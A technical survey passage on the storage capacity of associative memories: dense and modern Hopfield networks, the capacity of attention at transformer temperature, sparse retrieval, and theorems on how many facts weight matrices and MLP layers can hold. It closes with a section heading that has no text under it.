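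$$d^n-(d-2)^n\approx 2n\,d^{\,n-1}.$$

This is the signal that keeps the unit from flipping. Any other random pattern has an overlap of about $\sqrt d$, so the flip changes its contribution by about $2n\,d^{(n-1)/2}$, up or down with equal probability. These changes partly cancel, so across $N$ patterns they total about $\sqrt N$ times that amount. The signal therefore exceeds this total as long as $N$ is well below $d^{\,n-1}$.

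The full calculation adds a factor for the occasional large overlap, which matters more at higher powers. For recall without errors the limit is

$$N\approx\frac{d^{\,n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln d},$$

where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. With 1,000 units, the limit rises from the 72 patterns of the 1982 network to about 24,000 for the cube and 4.8 million for the fourth power.

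Consider a three-unit network with the patterns $(-1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. If the energy is minus the sum of the squared dot products between the state and each pattern, it is the same in all eight states, so the network stores nothing. If the dot products are cubed instead, the energy is $-24$ at each of the four patterns and $+24$ at the other four states. Flipping any one unit of a pattern leads to one of those high-energy states, so all four patterns are stable.

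Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, proved the power-$n$ limit for a closely related model and then worked out the limit for the exponential energy. If a fraction $\rho$ of the cue's units are wrong, its overlap with the right pattern is $d(1-2\rho)$. A rival pattern causes trouble only if its overlap with the cue comes close to that value. For a random rival, the probability of this is about $e^{-d\,I(1-2\rho)}$, with

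$$I(x)=\tfrac12\big[(1+x)\ln(1+x)+(1-x)\ln(1-x)\big].$$

Each of the $N$ patterns has about $N$ rivals, so retrieving all of them requires $N^2e^{-d\,I(1-2\rho)}$ to be small. $N$ must therefore be below $e^{d\,I(1-2\rho)/2}$, which equals $2^{d/2}$ for a perfect cue ($\rho=0$).

For 100 units, that is about $10^{15}$ patterns if the cues are perfect. It falls to about 98 million if the network must correct 10% of the units, and to about 690 if it must correct 25%. These numbers are only rough, because the theorem applies in the limit of large $d$. Capacity is still exponential in $d$ at each of these error rates.

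Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Yet another exponential Hopfield model*, simulated a network of 22 binary units and found that about 140,000 stored patterns were almost perfectly stable. They started each of these runs from the pattern itself. The network has 4.2 million possible states, so about one in thirty was a stored pattern. At that density, a pattern has on average 0.7 stored neighbours that differ from it in a single unit, so a cue with one error may well be another stored pattern.

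### The guarantee for continuous patterns

Attention uses continuous vectors, for which Ramsauer and colleagues needed a new definition of storage. A pattern counts as stored if it has a sphere around it from which every starting point converges to the same fixed point, and if the spheres of different patterns don't overlap. Their theorem assumes random patterns on a sphere of radius $K\sqrt{d-1}$. With probability $1-p$, the number that the network can store is at least

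$$N\ge\sqrt p\;c^{\,(d-1)/4},\qquad c=\frac{b}{W_0(e^{a+\ln b})},$$

where $b=\tfrac25K^2\beta$, $a=\tfrac{2}{d-1}\big(1+\ln(2\beta K^2p(d-1))\big)$, and $W_0$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. The theorem also requires $c$ to be large enough for the guaranteed count to reach two.

Ramsauer and colleagues give two sets of values, both with $\beta=1$ and $p=0.001$. For $d=20$ and $K=3$, $c$ is 3.15 and the formula guarantees 7 patterns. For $d=75$ and $K=1$, $c$ is 1.37 and it guarantees 11. Raising $d$ to 40 in the first case increases the guarantee to about 1,900, but both published cases guarantee fewer patterns than there are dimensions.

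The proof depends on the separation $\Delta_i$ between each pattern and its closest rival. *Hopular* (2022), which applies these networks to tables of data, states the condition explicitly:

$$\Delta_i\ge\frac{2}{\beta N}+\frac1\beta\ln\!\big(2(N-1)N\beta M^2\big),$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of $N$, while the closest pairs among random points on a sphere move together slowly in high dimensions. Together, these two facts produce the exponential count. Separation also controls accuracy. Close to a well-separated pattern, the distance from the pattern to its fixed point is at most $2e(N-1)M\exp(-\beta\Delta_i)$.

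### Exact thresholds

A worst-case guarantee can be far below what a typical network achieves. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated the number of patterns at which retrieval fails as $d$ grows large. They split the sum of exponentials in the energy into the term for the correct pattern and the sum of the other terms.

That total has the same form as a quantity in the random energy model, a physics model from around 1980 with exponentially many states whose energies are independent and random. Most of the total comes from a huge number of moderately similar patterns when $\beta$ is small, and from the few closest competing patterns when $\beta$ is large. In both cases, signal and noise are exponentials in $d$, so the one with the larger exponent is larger by an enormous factor. The threshold is therefore sharp, and comparing the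 two exponents is enough to find it.

Write the number of patterns as $N=e^{\alpha d}$. If the coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, a typical pattern can be retrieved up to

$$\alpha_1=\beta-\tfrac12\beta^2\quad(\beta<1),\qquad \alpha_1=\tfrac12\quad(\beta\ge1).$$

Retrieving every pattern is harder, because exponentially many random vectors include some unusually short ones, which get less attention weight than some longer ones. Lucibello and Mézard show that all patterns can be retrieved at least up to $\alpha=\tfrac14\ln2\approx0.17$ when $\beta$ is large.

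If all patterns have the same length, the two thresholds coincide and the limit on $\alpha$ grows without bound, like $\tfrac12\ln\beta$, although the region from which each pattern can be retrieved shrinks. Petrova, Polyachenko and State (2026), in *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory*, instead report a maximum of $\alpha=0.5$ for patterns on a sphere. Their result differs because they approximate overlaps as Gaussian, which lets the closest competing pattern match the target completely at $\alpha=0.5$. On a sphere, the largest overlap approaches a complete match without reaching it.

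For equal-length patterns at $\beta=1$, the exact threshold is $\alpha=0.62$, while the bound of Ramsauer and colleagues gives 0.074 in the same limit. With $d=75$, an exponent of 0.62 corresponds to about $10^{20}$ patterns, but the theorem guarantees only 11. Most of the gap is therefore due to the method of proof. The larger figure has weaker support, though, since Lucibello and Mézard describe their arguments as partly non-rigorous, and they could simulate only small $d$ because the number of patterns grows exponentially.

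They also find that a lightly loaded memory can retrieve the right pattern from a very poor cue. With 1,000 patterns in 1,000 dimensions and $\beta$ of order 1, a random cue needs a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 to that pattern.

### Attention at its own temperature

Transformers use a much smaller $\beta$ of $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the dimension of a head's keys. For keys with independent coordinates of variance 1 and a query equal to one of them, the matching score is $\beta d=\sqrt d$. The other scores are roughly standard normal, and their exponentials average $e^{1/2}$. The right key therefore has half of the softmax weight when

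$$e^{\sqrt d}=N e^{1/2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad N=e^{\sqrt d-1/2}.$$

Putting $\beta=1/\sqrt d$ into the threshold of Lucibello and Mézard gives the same result. They treat this scaling separately and find that the capacity is $e^{\sqrt d}$ to leading order. Requiring more of the weight lowers the count:

| Key dimension | Right key has 50% of the weight | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,800 keys | 200 | 18 |
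| 128 | 50,000 | 5,500 | 500 |
| 256 | 5.4 million | 600,000 | 54,000 |

Doubling the dimension $d$ from 64 to 128 raises the count from 1,800 to 50,000. If capacity were exponential in $d$, doubling $d$ would square the count, to about 3.3 million. These counts assume that the query matches the key perfectly. With $d=128$ and a query whose cosine similarity to the key is 0.5, the count drops from 50,000 to about 170.

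The theorem of Ramsauer and colleagues gives no guarantee at this temperature for $d=64$ or $d=128$, because $c$ is too small to meet its condition. For example, with 1,000 keys and $d=64$, the separation requirement is a gap of 133, but a typical key has a gap of about 38. Retrieval can still work with 1,000 keys because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Commercial models have accepted prompts of a million tokens since 2024, far more than the first two rows of the table allow. But trained projections can make keys and queries longer, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$. With $d=128$, lengthening both by 14% moves the 50% threshold to a million keys, and lengthening them by about a third gives the right key 99% of the weight at that size. With $d=64$, the 50% threshold needs an increase of 40%. The standard temperature therefore sets no fixed limit on context memory,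 but a head searching a long prompt must learn to concentrate its attention more than it would with random keys at the usual scale.

Attention's output can also remain useful past the threshold. With $d=64$ and 1,800 keys, the right key gets about half of the weight and the next-highest key gets only about 0.5%. The rest is spread over keys that barely match. If their values are unrelated vectors of equal length, they mostly cancel, leaving noise of about 2% of a value's length. The output is then roughly half the right value, and a later step that picks the closest candidate from a list can still identify it. The Hopfield criterion counts this as failure because it requires retrieving the pattern itself.

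### What the memory costs

In all of these results, attention still stores every key in full and computes $N$ dot products per lookup. For the two-layer network, Krotov and Hopfield therefore write the capacity for power $n$ as the smaller of $d^{\,n-1}$ and the number of hidden neurons.

With 1,000 units and a cubic energy, a network needs 24,000 hidden neurons, each with 1,000 connections, to store the 24,000 patterns. That is 24 million connections for 24 million bits, or one bit per connection. Hopfield's 1982 network stores about a quarter of a bit per weight at the same size. The cubic network therefore stores more than 100 times as many patterns, but only about four times as many bits per connection. At the exponential limit for 100 binary units, writing down the $2^{50}$ patterns would take 14 petabytes.

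*Hopular* stores the whole training set in each layer and cites the capacity theorem to argue that even hundreds of thousands of samples will fit if the dimension is large enough.

A recent network saves space by letting memories share hidden neurons. Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, replaced the competition between hidden neurons with a threshold, so that several can be active at once. Each memory is then a combination of active neurons, and under certain conditions all $2^h$ combinations of $h$ hidden neurons are stable.

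The main condition is that visible neurons greatly outnumber hidden ones. Each of the $h$ hidden neurons has a random vector of connections to the $d$ visible neurons, and these vectors are nearly orthogonal when $d$ is large. A hidden neuron therefore receives back its own previous state (0 or 1) plus noise with a standard deviation of at most about $\sqrt{(h+1)/d}$. With 100 visible neurons for every hidden one, as in the simulations, the noise is around 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is then about five standard deviations from either state, so errors are rare.

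Fifty hidden neurons give $2^{50}$ stable states, but one can't choose these memories freely. Each state is a sum of some of the same 50 vectors, so those vectors determine the whole set. In the Hopfield theorems, by contrast, each random pattern can be unrelated to the rest.

To store real images, Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues trained the connections. With 784 visible and 50 hidden neurons, the network stored 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as 57,913 distinct stable states. The connection matrix has 39,200 entries, while the images have 47 million pixels, so the network compresses the images. The compression is lossy because 50 on-off neurons can specify at most 50 bits per image, but the recalled digits are recognisable reconstructions. For 50,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a network with 3,072 visible and 500 hidden neurons had 49,982 distinct states. These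 states were stable even though the network had only about six visible neurons per hidden neuron, which violates the theory's main assumption.

Sharing neurons also changes what a fixed point means. The trained network settled into interpretable states for images it had never stored. Such states would count as spurious in Hopfield's 1982 network, but here they are new combinations of learned parts. A state's stability is therefore no evidence that it was in the training data.

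### Patterns that resemble each other

The theorems rely on each pattern overlapping most with itself, which is true of random patterns of equal length but often not of real data. Suppose two images have pixel values $(0.2,0.2)$ and $(0.9,0.8)$. The dim image has an overlap of 0.08 with itself and 0.34 with the bright one, so its separation is negative. Even when the cue is a perfect copy of the dim image, the update moves towards the bright one, and raising $\beta$ moves it further in that direction.

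Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, tested retrieval by adding noise to a stored image, applying one update with $\beta=1$, and counting a success if the mean squared error was below 0.1. The standard modern Hopfield network fell below 90% success with 10 stored images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Normalising the similarity scores raised its capacity to 870 images on CIFAR-10, so much of the failure came from the scale of the scores. That capacity is still well below the 3,072 coordinates of each image, and far below a number exponential in that dimension.

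The paper's own network, S-Hop, passes each coordinate through two nonlinear functions before comparing patterns, and changes the update to match. Its success rate stayed above 90% with up to 500 images without normalisation, the most tested in that setting, and with up to 5,000 with normalisation. However, the success criterion is so lenient that a network returning its cue unchanged would pass, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a mean squared error of about 0.09. The test therefore mainly detects whether a network avoids retrieving the wrong image, and is a weak measure of how well it removes noise.

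Keys in a prompt are probably more like these images than like random vectors. The same word can occur hundreds of times in a long document, with keys that differ only through context and position. A head can separate those occurrences only if its projections amplify the differences, and we can't determine whether they do from a count that assumes independent keys.

Structure in the patterns can also raise the number that can be stored. Vermet (2026), in *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities*, studies binary patterns with few active units. For interactions of fixed order $n$, the natural storage scale is $d^n/(\ln d)^n$, compared with about $d^{\,n-1}$ for patterns that are half active. But each sparse pattern carries less information. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 units are active takes about 78 bits, while an unrestricted pattern of the same length takes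 1,000 bits.

### Retrieval that ignores poor matches

A separate line of work keeps the patterns as they are and makes the attention weights sparse. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ with the query $(0.8,0.3)$ and $\beta=2$, the scores are 1.6, 0.6 and $-1.6$. Softmax gives the first pattern 71% of the weight, while sparsemax gives it all the weight, so a single update returns that pattern exactly.

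Sparsemax retrieves a pattern exactly when its score, scaled by $\beta$, exceeds the next-highest scaled score by at least 1, regardless of how many other patterns are stored. With softmax, the required lead grows with $\ln N$, because many tiny weights can add up to a large one. In the earlier example with $d=64$, sparsemax at the transformer's temperature would remove the dilution. For a million random keys of length 8, the chance that any other key's scaled score comes within 1 of the matching key's is about one in a million or less.

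Hu and colleagues state that the sparse retrieval error is never larger than the dense one for a query near the pattern. This can fail when patterns are close together, because errors from other patterns on opposite sides can cancel. For example, with unit vectors at angles of 0, 0.2 and $-0.2$ radians, a query at 0.05 and $\beta=50$, sparsemax drops the third vector and retrieves a point 0.050 from the first, while softmax keeps all three and retrieves a point 0.042 from the first.

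They also derive an error bound that depends on sparsity, and use it to argue that noise affects the sparse model only linearly. That bound is never below $M(1+\sqrt d)$, where $M$ is again the length of the longest pattern. Any weighted average of the patterns lies within $2M$ of each of them, and $2M$ never exceeds $M(1+\sqrt d)$, so the bound adds no information. The required lead of 1 is a better reason to expect the sparse model to have an advantage in large memories.

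Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained softmax and sparse versions of a classifier to detect whether a set of bit strings contained one of several target patterns. Both had perfect accuracy with up to 100 strings. With 200, the softmax version fell to 49%, which is chance level, while the sparse version stayed at 99.8%. In a second test with 200 strings, each positive set contained two targets, and the sparse version reached only 73%. That task should be easier, so the exact figures probably depend on training details. On four real datasets, the sparse version was slightly better on three and slightly worse on one.

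A stricter cut-off makes a memory more robust to random disturbances of its state. Petrova and colleagues compare the usual exponential with a function that drops to almost zero beyond a set distance. If that distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, a memory can hold up to about 270,000 random patterns in 100 dimensions without interference from wrong patterns, and they find that retrieval then survives any level of disturbance. With the exponential, strong enough disturbance destroys retrieval whenever the number of stored patterns grows exponentially with the dimension. However, a cue that starts outside the cut-off distance is not pulled towards the right pattern.

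## Theorems on how many facts weight matrices and MLP layers can hold

A model's number of weights stays fixed as it stores more associations, whereas a modern Hopfield network's list of patterns grows. For memory stored in weights, it is therefore useful to compare the number of associations with the number of parameters.

Most of this work uses the retrieval criterion of a language model that always picks its most likely next token. With keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and a memory matrix $W$, association $i$ counts as stored if

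$$v_i\cdot Wk_i>v_j\cdot Wk_i\quad\text{for every }j\neq i.$$

In other words, the right answer must outscore every other answer.

### Why overlapping keys allow more associations

At most $d$ nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so a memory with orthogonal keys can hold at most $d$ associations. Far more vectors can be nearly orthogonal, as random vectors usually are in high dimensions. For example, two random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/32.

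These small overlaps cause crosstalk, but it does less harm than its size suggests. Suppose an outer-product memory with $d=1{,}024$ holds $n=48{,}600$ random pairs. Looking up a key returns the right value plus crosstalk that is about $\sqrt{n/d}$, or 6.9, times as long as the value. The output is useless as a copy of the value, but the crosstalk points in a random direction, so its component along each candidate answer is only about 1/32 of its length. The right answer scores about 1 and each wrong answer scores about 0, in both cases give or take 0.22.

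*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that this memory can store $n$ associations once $d^2$ exceeds $n$ times a power of $\ln n$. Capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces exactly this outer-product matrix.

Their theorem requires every key to have a different answer, and without that condition the capacity can fall back to the order of $d$. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The choice depends only on the dot product of the key with $W^\top(v_1-v_2)$, a vector of $d$ numbers, so most of the matrix is wasted. For random keys, a classical result by Thomas Cover puts the limit at about $2d$ facts. Many real facts share answers, such as the birth years of thousands of people, so the larger capacity doesn't automatically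 apply to them.

### The exact limit for one matrix

Barnfield and colleagues replaced the unspecified power of $\ln n$ with an exact threshold for random Gaussian keys and values. A rough argument gives the answer. The score of each wrong answer behaves like a Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sqrt n/d$. The largest of $n$ such numbers is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above zero. The right answer, with a score near 1, wins if it exceeds this maximum, which requires

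$$d^2>2\,n\ln n.$$

They proved that the constant 2 is correct for large $d$. Above the threshold, some matrix almost certainly stores all $n$ associations, while below it almost certainly none does.

For $d=1{,}024$, the threshold is about 48,600 associations. At about $\log_2 n$ bits each, they hold $d^2/(2\ln2)$ bits in total, or 0.72 bits per parameter in the limit. This is a calculation from the theorem and not a measurement of any model. (At this size the figure is closer to 0.65, because no two keys share an answer and each assignment leaves fewer choices for the rest.)

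The limit also arrives slowly. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that changes the threshold to

$$d^2\approx n\,(2\ln n-3\ln\ln n),$$

which would raise the count for $d=1{,}024$ to about 70,000. The correction comes from a simplified model in which all the comparisons are independent. When they trained matrices of seven different sizes, the fitted coefficient was $-2.97$, very close to the predicted $-3$.

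The outer-product memory can't reach this threshold. It needs $d^2>8\,n\ln n$, which allows only about 13,800 associations at $d=1{,}024$, because the scores of the right answers vary too. For the worst of the $n$ keys, the right answer's score falls below 1 by about as much as the highest wrong answer's score rises above 0. Allowing for both deviations requires twice the dimension, and so four times the parameters.

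Between the two thresholds, the outer-product memory fails on only a small share of the keys. The proof therefore reserves some coordinates for a second memory that stores corrections for those keys alone. The reserved share, $(\ln n)^{-1/8}$, goes to zero as $n$ grows but is still 74% for 48,600 associations. The construction proves that a good matrix exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one.

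Barnfield and colleagues prove that no matrix works below the threshold by writing each comparison as a matrix $(v_i-v_j)k_i^\top$, whose inner product with $W$ must be positive. If some positively weighted sum of these matrices is zero, no $W$ can satisfy all the comparisons, because the sum's inner product with $W$ would have to be both zero and positive. The simplest case is one key paired with two different answers, where each answer would have to score higher than the other. With too many associations, a less obvious cancellation of this kind almost certainly exists among the roughly $n^2$ comparisons.

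### What training finds, and how it beats the outer product

Training can find a good matrix when the keys and values are fixed. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is then a convex function of $W$, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With a vanishingly small penalty on large weights, the minimum stores every association if any matrix can. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) compares how fast Muon and stochastic gradient descent learn the associations. Muon is an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across its directions. After one step of Muon, the number of stored items already exceeds $d$ by a factor that grows as a power of $d$. With more steps, both methods approach the optimal capacity.

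Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently reached the same threshold in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* and studied how the best matrix differs from the outer product. They simplified the problem by giving each key its own separate set of competing answers. A random matrix then gets one association right with probability $1/n$ and all of them with probability $n^{-n} = e^{-n\ln n}$. Since $W$ has $d^2$ adjustable numbers, the limit should come when $n\ln n$ reaches a fixed fraction of $d^2$. They used methods from statistical physics to calculate the fraction as 1/2, and later proved it for the simplified problem, starting from a draft proof by the language model Claude Opus 5.5.

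The outer product gives right answers a high average score, but the scores vary widely, so some are too low to beat a competitor while most are higher than they need to be. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the best matrix gives all the right answers nearly the same score, just above the strongest competitor's. This uses the parameters well, but it leaves right answers only a small margin when the memory is nearly full.

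They extended the calculation to matrices of limited rank, which matters for transformers because the product of an attention head's value and output matrices has low rank. Halving the rank lowers the threshold for $n\ln n/d^2$ only from 0.50 to 0.46, and quartering it lowers the threshold to 0.31. A quarter-rank matrix stored as two factors has half as many parameters as a full one, so it stores slightly more per parameter. For the original problem, they proved that these capacities are achievable but not that they are the maximum. Limiting the rank also makes the training problem non-convex, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best matrix, although it came close to the prediction in their simulations.

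### When the right answer only has to rank high

A matrix inside a transformer doesn't produce the final answer, so later layers might still pick out the right answer if it is among the leading candidates. This weaker requirement removes the factor of $\ln n$, so $n$ can grow in proportion to $d^2$.

Barnfield and colleagues require the right answer to outscore the average of the top fraction $r$ of its competitors. This guarantees it a place in the top fraction $r$ of the ranking. If $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of a standard normal variable, the critical load is

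$$\frac{n}{d^2}=\frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(1-r))}{r}.$$

With $d=1{,}024$, the formula gives about 129,000 associations if the right answer must rank in the top 1%, and about 258,000 if it must rank in the top 10%. A negligible fraction of keys may fail to meet these requirements. The choice of matrix also matters here, since an outer-product memory storing 129,000 associations would leave about 30% of the right answers outside the top 1%.

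However, the top 1% of 129,000 answers is 1,290 candidates, so the larger capacity is useful only if a later part of the network can choose among them.

### MLP layers and sharper kernels

A single matrix compares keys by their plain dot product. Nichani and colleagues showed how the hidden layer of an MLP can provide a more selective comparison. They fill the first matrix with random numbers, so that each of the $m$ hidden units has a random weight vector $w_i$. The output vector of unit $i$ is then a sum over all the facts,

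$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,h_q(w_i\cdot k_j),$$

where $h_q$ is a particular polynomial of degree $q$. With enough hidden units, their combined output is approximately

$$\text{MLP}(x)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,(k_j\cdot x)^q.$$

For $q=3$ and $d=1{,}024$, a typical overlap shrinks from 1/32 to 1/32,768. Krotov and Hopfield also used higher powers to shrink overlaps, but each of their memories needed its own hidden neuron, whereas here every hidden unit contributes to every memory. Capacity is limited because a finite number of random units reproduces the power only with some error. Balancing these errors allows a number of associations proportional to $md$, apart from logarithmic factors. The technical version of the proof also adjusts the first layer's weights slightly.

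For the MLP layers that Geva and colleagues studied, $md$ is about 4.2 million, roughly a thousand times the number of hidden units.

The logarithmic factors are too large to ignore, though. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives the proven parameter count for this construction as $n(\ln n)^{12}$. For 50,000 facts, $(\ln n)^{12}$ is about 2.6 trillion, so the theorem describes how capacity grows but guarantees nothing for a network of realistic size. Nichani and colleagues provide better evidence from training. They trained small MLPs to assign each key its own label and recorded the largest number of keys, $n$, that each network could learn with at least 99% accuracy. As the networks grew, $n\ln n$ rose in proportion to $md$.

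No construction can use far fewer bits, because storing $n$ independent choices among $M$ answers takes at least $n\log_2M$ bits. Other researchers have built networks that memorise $n$ labels with only about $\sqrt n$ parameters, but each parameter then needs about $\sqrt n$ bits of precision. Nichani and colleagues' constructions work with low-precision parameters, which is closer to how language models run. Their parameter count leaves out the embeddings, which they treat as fixed vectors that the rest of the network supplies.

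The same argument limits how quickly the loss can fall as memory grows. If the frequency of the $x$-th most common fact is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$, the loss for a memory of $B$ bits can't fall faster than $B^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1.5$, halving the loss takes four times the memory. An MLP comes close to this bound by storing the most common facts and ignoring the rest.

### Facts with a subject and a relation

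Recalling that Paris is the capital of France takes two cues, the country and the relation "capital". Nichani and colleagues modeled this with a task in which a one-layer transformer must output the answer matching one subject token and one relation token placed among random noise tokens. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. Each relation has its own set of at most $D$ answers, and these sets don't overlap.

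They proved that the transformer can solve this task in two ways. In the first, attention stores all the facts. Each head attends to its own group of subjects and relations and ignores the noise. Its value and output matrices then act as an outer-product memory that maps a token to the sum of all the answers connected with it. The sum for "France" includes Paris and the French president, while the sum for "capital" includes every capital. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets twice the score of any other.

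In the second construction, attention finds the subject and the relation and adds their vectors. An MLP then maps each sum to its answer. This requires $md$ to be on the order of $SR$, again up to logarithmic factors. Both constructions need enough attention capacity to separate the subjects and relations from the noise.

Either attention or MLP layers can therefore hold the facts. In training experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, replacing MLP parameters with attention parameters left accuracy nearly perfect until attention could no longer filter out the noise. Across many model shapes, the largest number of facts a model learned grew in proportion to its total parameters, which suggests that trained models store facts in both types of layer. However, accuracy alone can't show where a model stores a given fact, and capacity theory gives no reason to expect real models to store facts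 only in MLP layers.

Nichani and colleagues also calculated how many bits the task requires at a minimum. Up to a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$SR\log_2D+(1-c)\,RD\log_2(|V|/D),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations, 8 answers per relation and a vocabulary of 100,000, the first term is 30,000 bits. The second is at most about 1,100 bits, which is the cost of knowing which tokens can answer which relation. Most of the storage goes to linking particular subjects to their answers.

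### Learning the relation before the subject

Training first learns which answers fit a relation, which also takes less storage than the individual facts. For a simplified transformer without the softmax and with orthogonal embeddings, Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps eventually learns every fact. When subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model first passes through a stage in which it answers from the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it gives the capital of a random country. They call this hallucination because the answer is plausible but wrong.

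A likely reason is that, with 16 subjects and 4 relations, each relation appears in four times as many training examples as each subject, so its weights grow faster. In an experiment of this size with 8 answers per relation, the loss started near $\ln32$, which corresponds to guessing among all the answers. It then stayed for a while at $\ln8$, which corresponds to guessing among the answers to the right relation, before falling to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects in this setting, so this stage also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. It also occurred in a version with softmax attention and random embeddings.

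The theorem about training and the theorems about capacity apply to different models. The training theorem assumes orthogonal embeddings, which make the dynamics tractable but rule out the overlap that lets weights store more than $d$ associations. The convergence proof therefore doesn't show that gradient descent can fill a transformer to capacity. It also doesn't explain every hallucination in a large model, since a model can also generate false answers to questions its training data never covered.

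### An MLP rewritten as a Hebbian memory

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, connected MLP layers to outer-product memories more directly. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of hidden-unit outputs for input $x$, so that $\text{MLP}(x)=B\,\phi(x)$ for some output matrix $B$. For any $n$ example inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i=\text{MLP}(x_i)$, they show that

$$\text{MLP}(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top,$$

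provided that $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse. The right-hand side is an outer-product memory with the hidden activations as keys. The factor $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for the fact that some patterns of activity are more common than others. The proof is short: replacing each $y_i$ with $B\,\phi(x_i)$ produces a copy of $\hat\Sigma$, which cancels its inverse.

The identity holds even for examples unrelated to the MLP's training data, so it doesn't show which facts an MLP stores. Its practical use is in designing an MLP by choosing a good comparison function and writing the facts in as outer products.

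Their basic design multiplies two random projections of the input, which approximates the square of the dot product, $(k\cdot x)^2$. It has the same form as the gated MLP layers in many current models, but without the nonlinear function on the gate. For random keys and values, the margin is at least about

$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{n\ln n}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as $md$ is larger than a fixed multiple of $n\ln n$. This growth rate matches the information-theoretic minimum when each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. However, the design itself uses real-valued parameters, and storing them with limited precision adds another logarithmic factor to the total number of bits.

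To store the same number of facts in practice, the design of Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best design of Garcia and colleagues, which replaces the random matrices with ones fitted to the keys and values by least squares. The Garcia design still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. The theory accounts for how capacity grows with size, but trained networks need fewer parameters than any known construction.

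### Why attention requires a margin

An isolated MLP recalls a fact correctly if the right answer scores higher than every other answer by any positive margin. But inside a transformer, attention leaves a little weight on irrelevant tokens, so the MLP receives a shifted version of the key. If the shift has length at most $\varepsilon$, and the MLP can amplify a change in its input by at most a factor $L$, the output can move by up to $L\varepsilon$. When the margin is small, this can be enough to make a wrong answer score highest.

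Garcia and colleagues tested this with a task in which one key appears among junk tokens. They inserted frozen fact-storing MLPs of different widths into a one-layer transformer. An MLP stored the whole set of facts as soon as its smallest margin became positive, but the transformer matched that accuracy only once the margin was well above zero. Longer stretches of junk made the problem worse by increasing the worst-case shift. A memory filled close to its theoretical capacity would therefore be a poor component for a transformer, because its right answers score only slightly higher than wrong ones.

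They proved that the $n\ln n$ growth rate also holds inside a one-layer transformer if the margin is large enough and the attention noise is bounded. In experiments with one-layer transformers, the earlier design needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters as their best design, which needed at most three times as many as trained MLPs.

The embeddings in real language models cluster together instead of pointing in random directions. Garcia and colleagues give three measures of how much this hurts:

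- Key crowding is the extent to which looking up one fact activates others.
- Value crowding is the extent to which the answers resemble each other.
- Alignment is the extent to which the facts that a lookup wrongly activates are also the ones with confusable answers.

The number of parameters required grows with the square of the product of these factors, so doubling any one of them quadruples the number of parameters. A stronger signal from the right fact reduces the number required. In tests with varying degrees of crowding, the bounds tracked the measured margins with $R^2$ of at least 0.95, but nobody has used them to explain the MLP layers of a pretrained model.

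When values have different lengths, an MLP that outputs an exact copy of the correct value can still retrieve the wrong one. Dugan and colleagues consider two values that point the same way, one with length 1 and the other with length 2. If the MLP outputs the shorter value, that value scores 1 and the longer one scores 2, so the MLP retrieves the longer one. The best output for retrieving the shorter value points in the opposite direction, which gives scores of $-1$ and $-2$. They define a measure of how easy a set of values is to tell apart when the MLP's outputs are unrestricted, and it predicted the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs with $R^2$ above 0.97.

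Spreading clustered values out before building the MLP reduced its size by a factor of up to 32. But undoing the spreading afterwards makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, which makes the MLP harder for a transformer to use. Dugan and colleagues found a general trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how reliably attention can retrieve them.

### Replacing the whole memory

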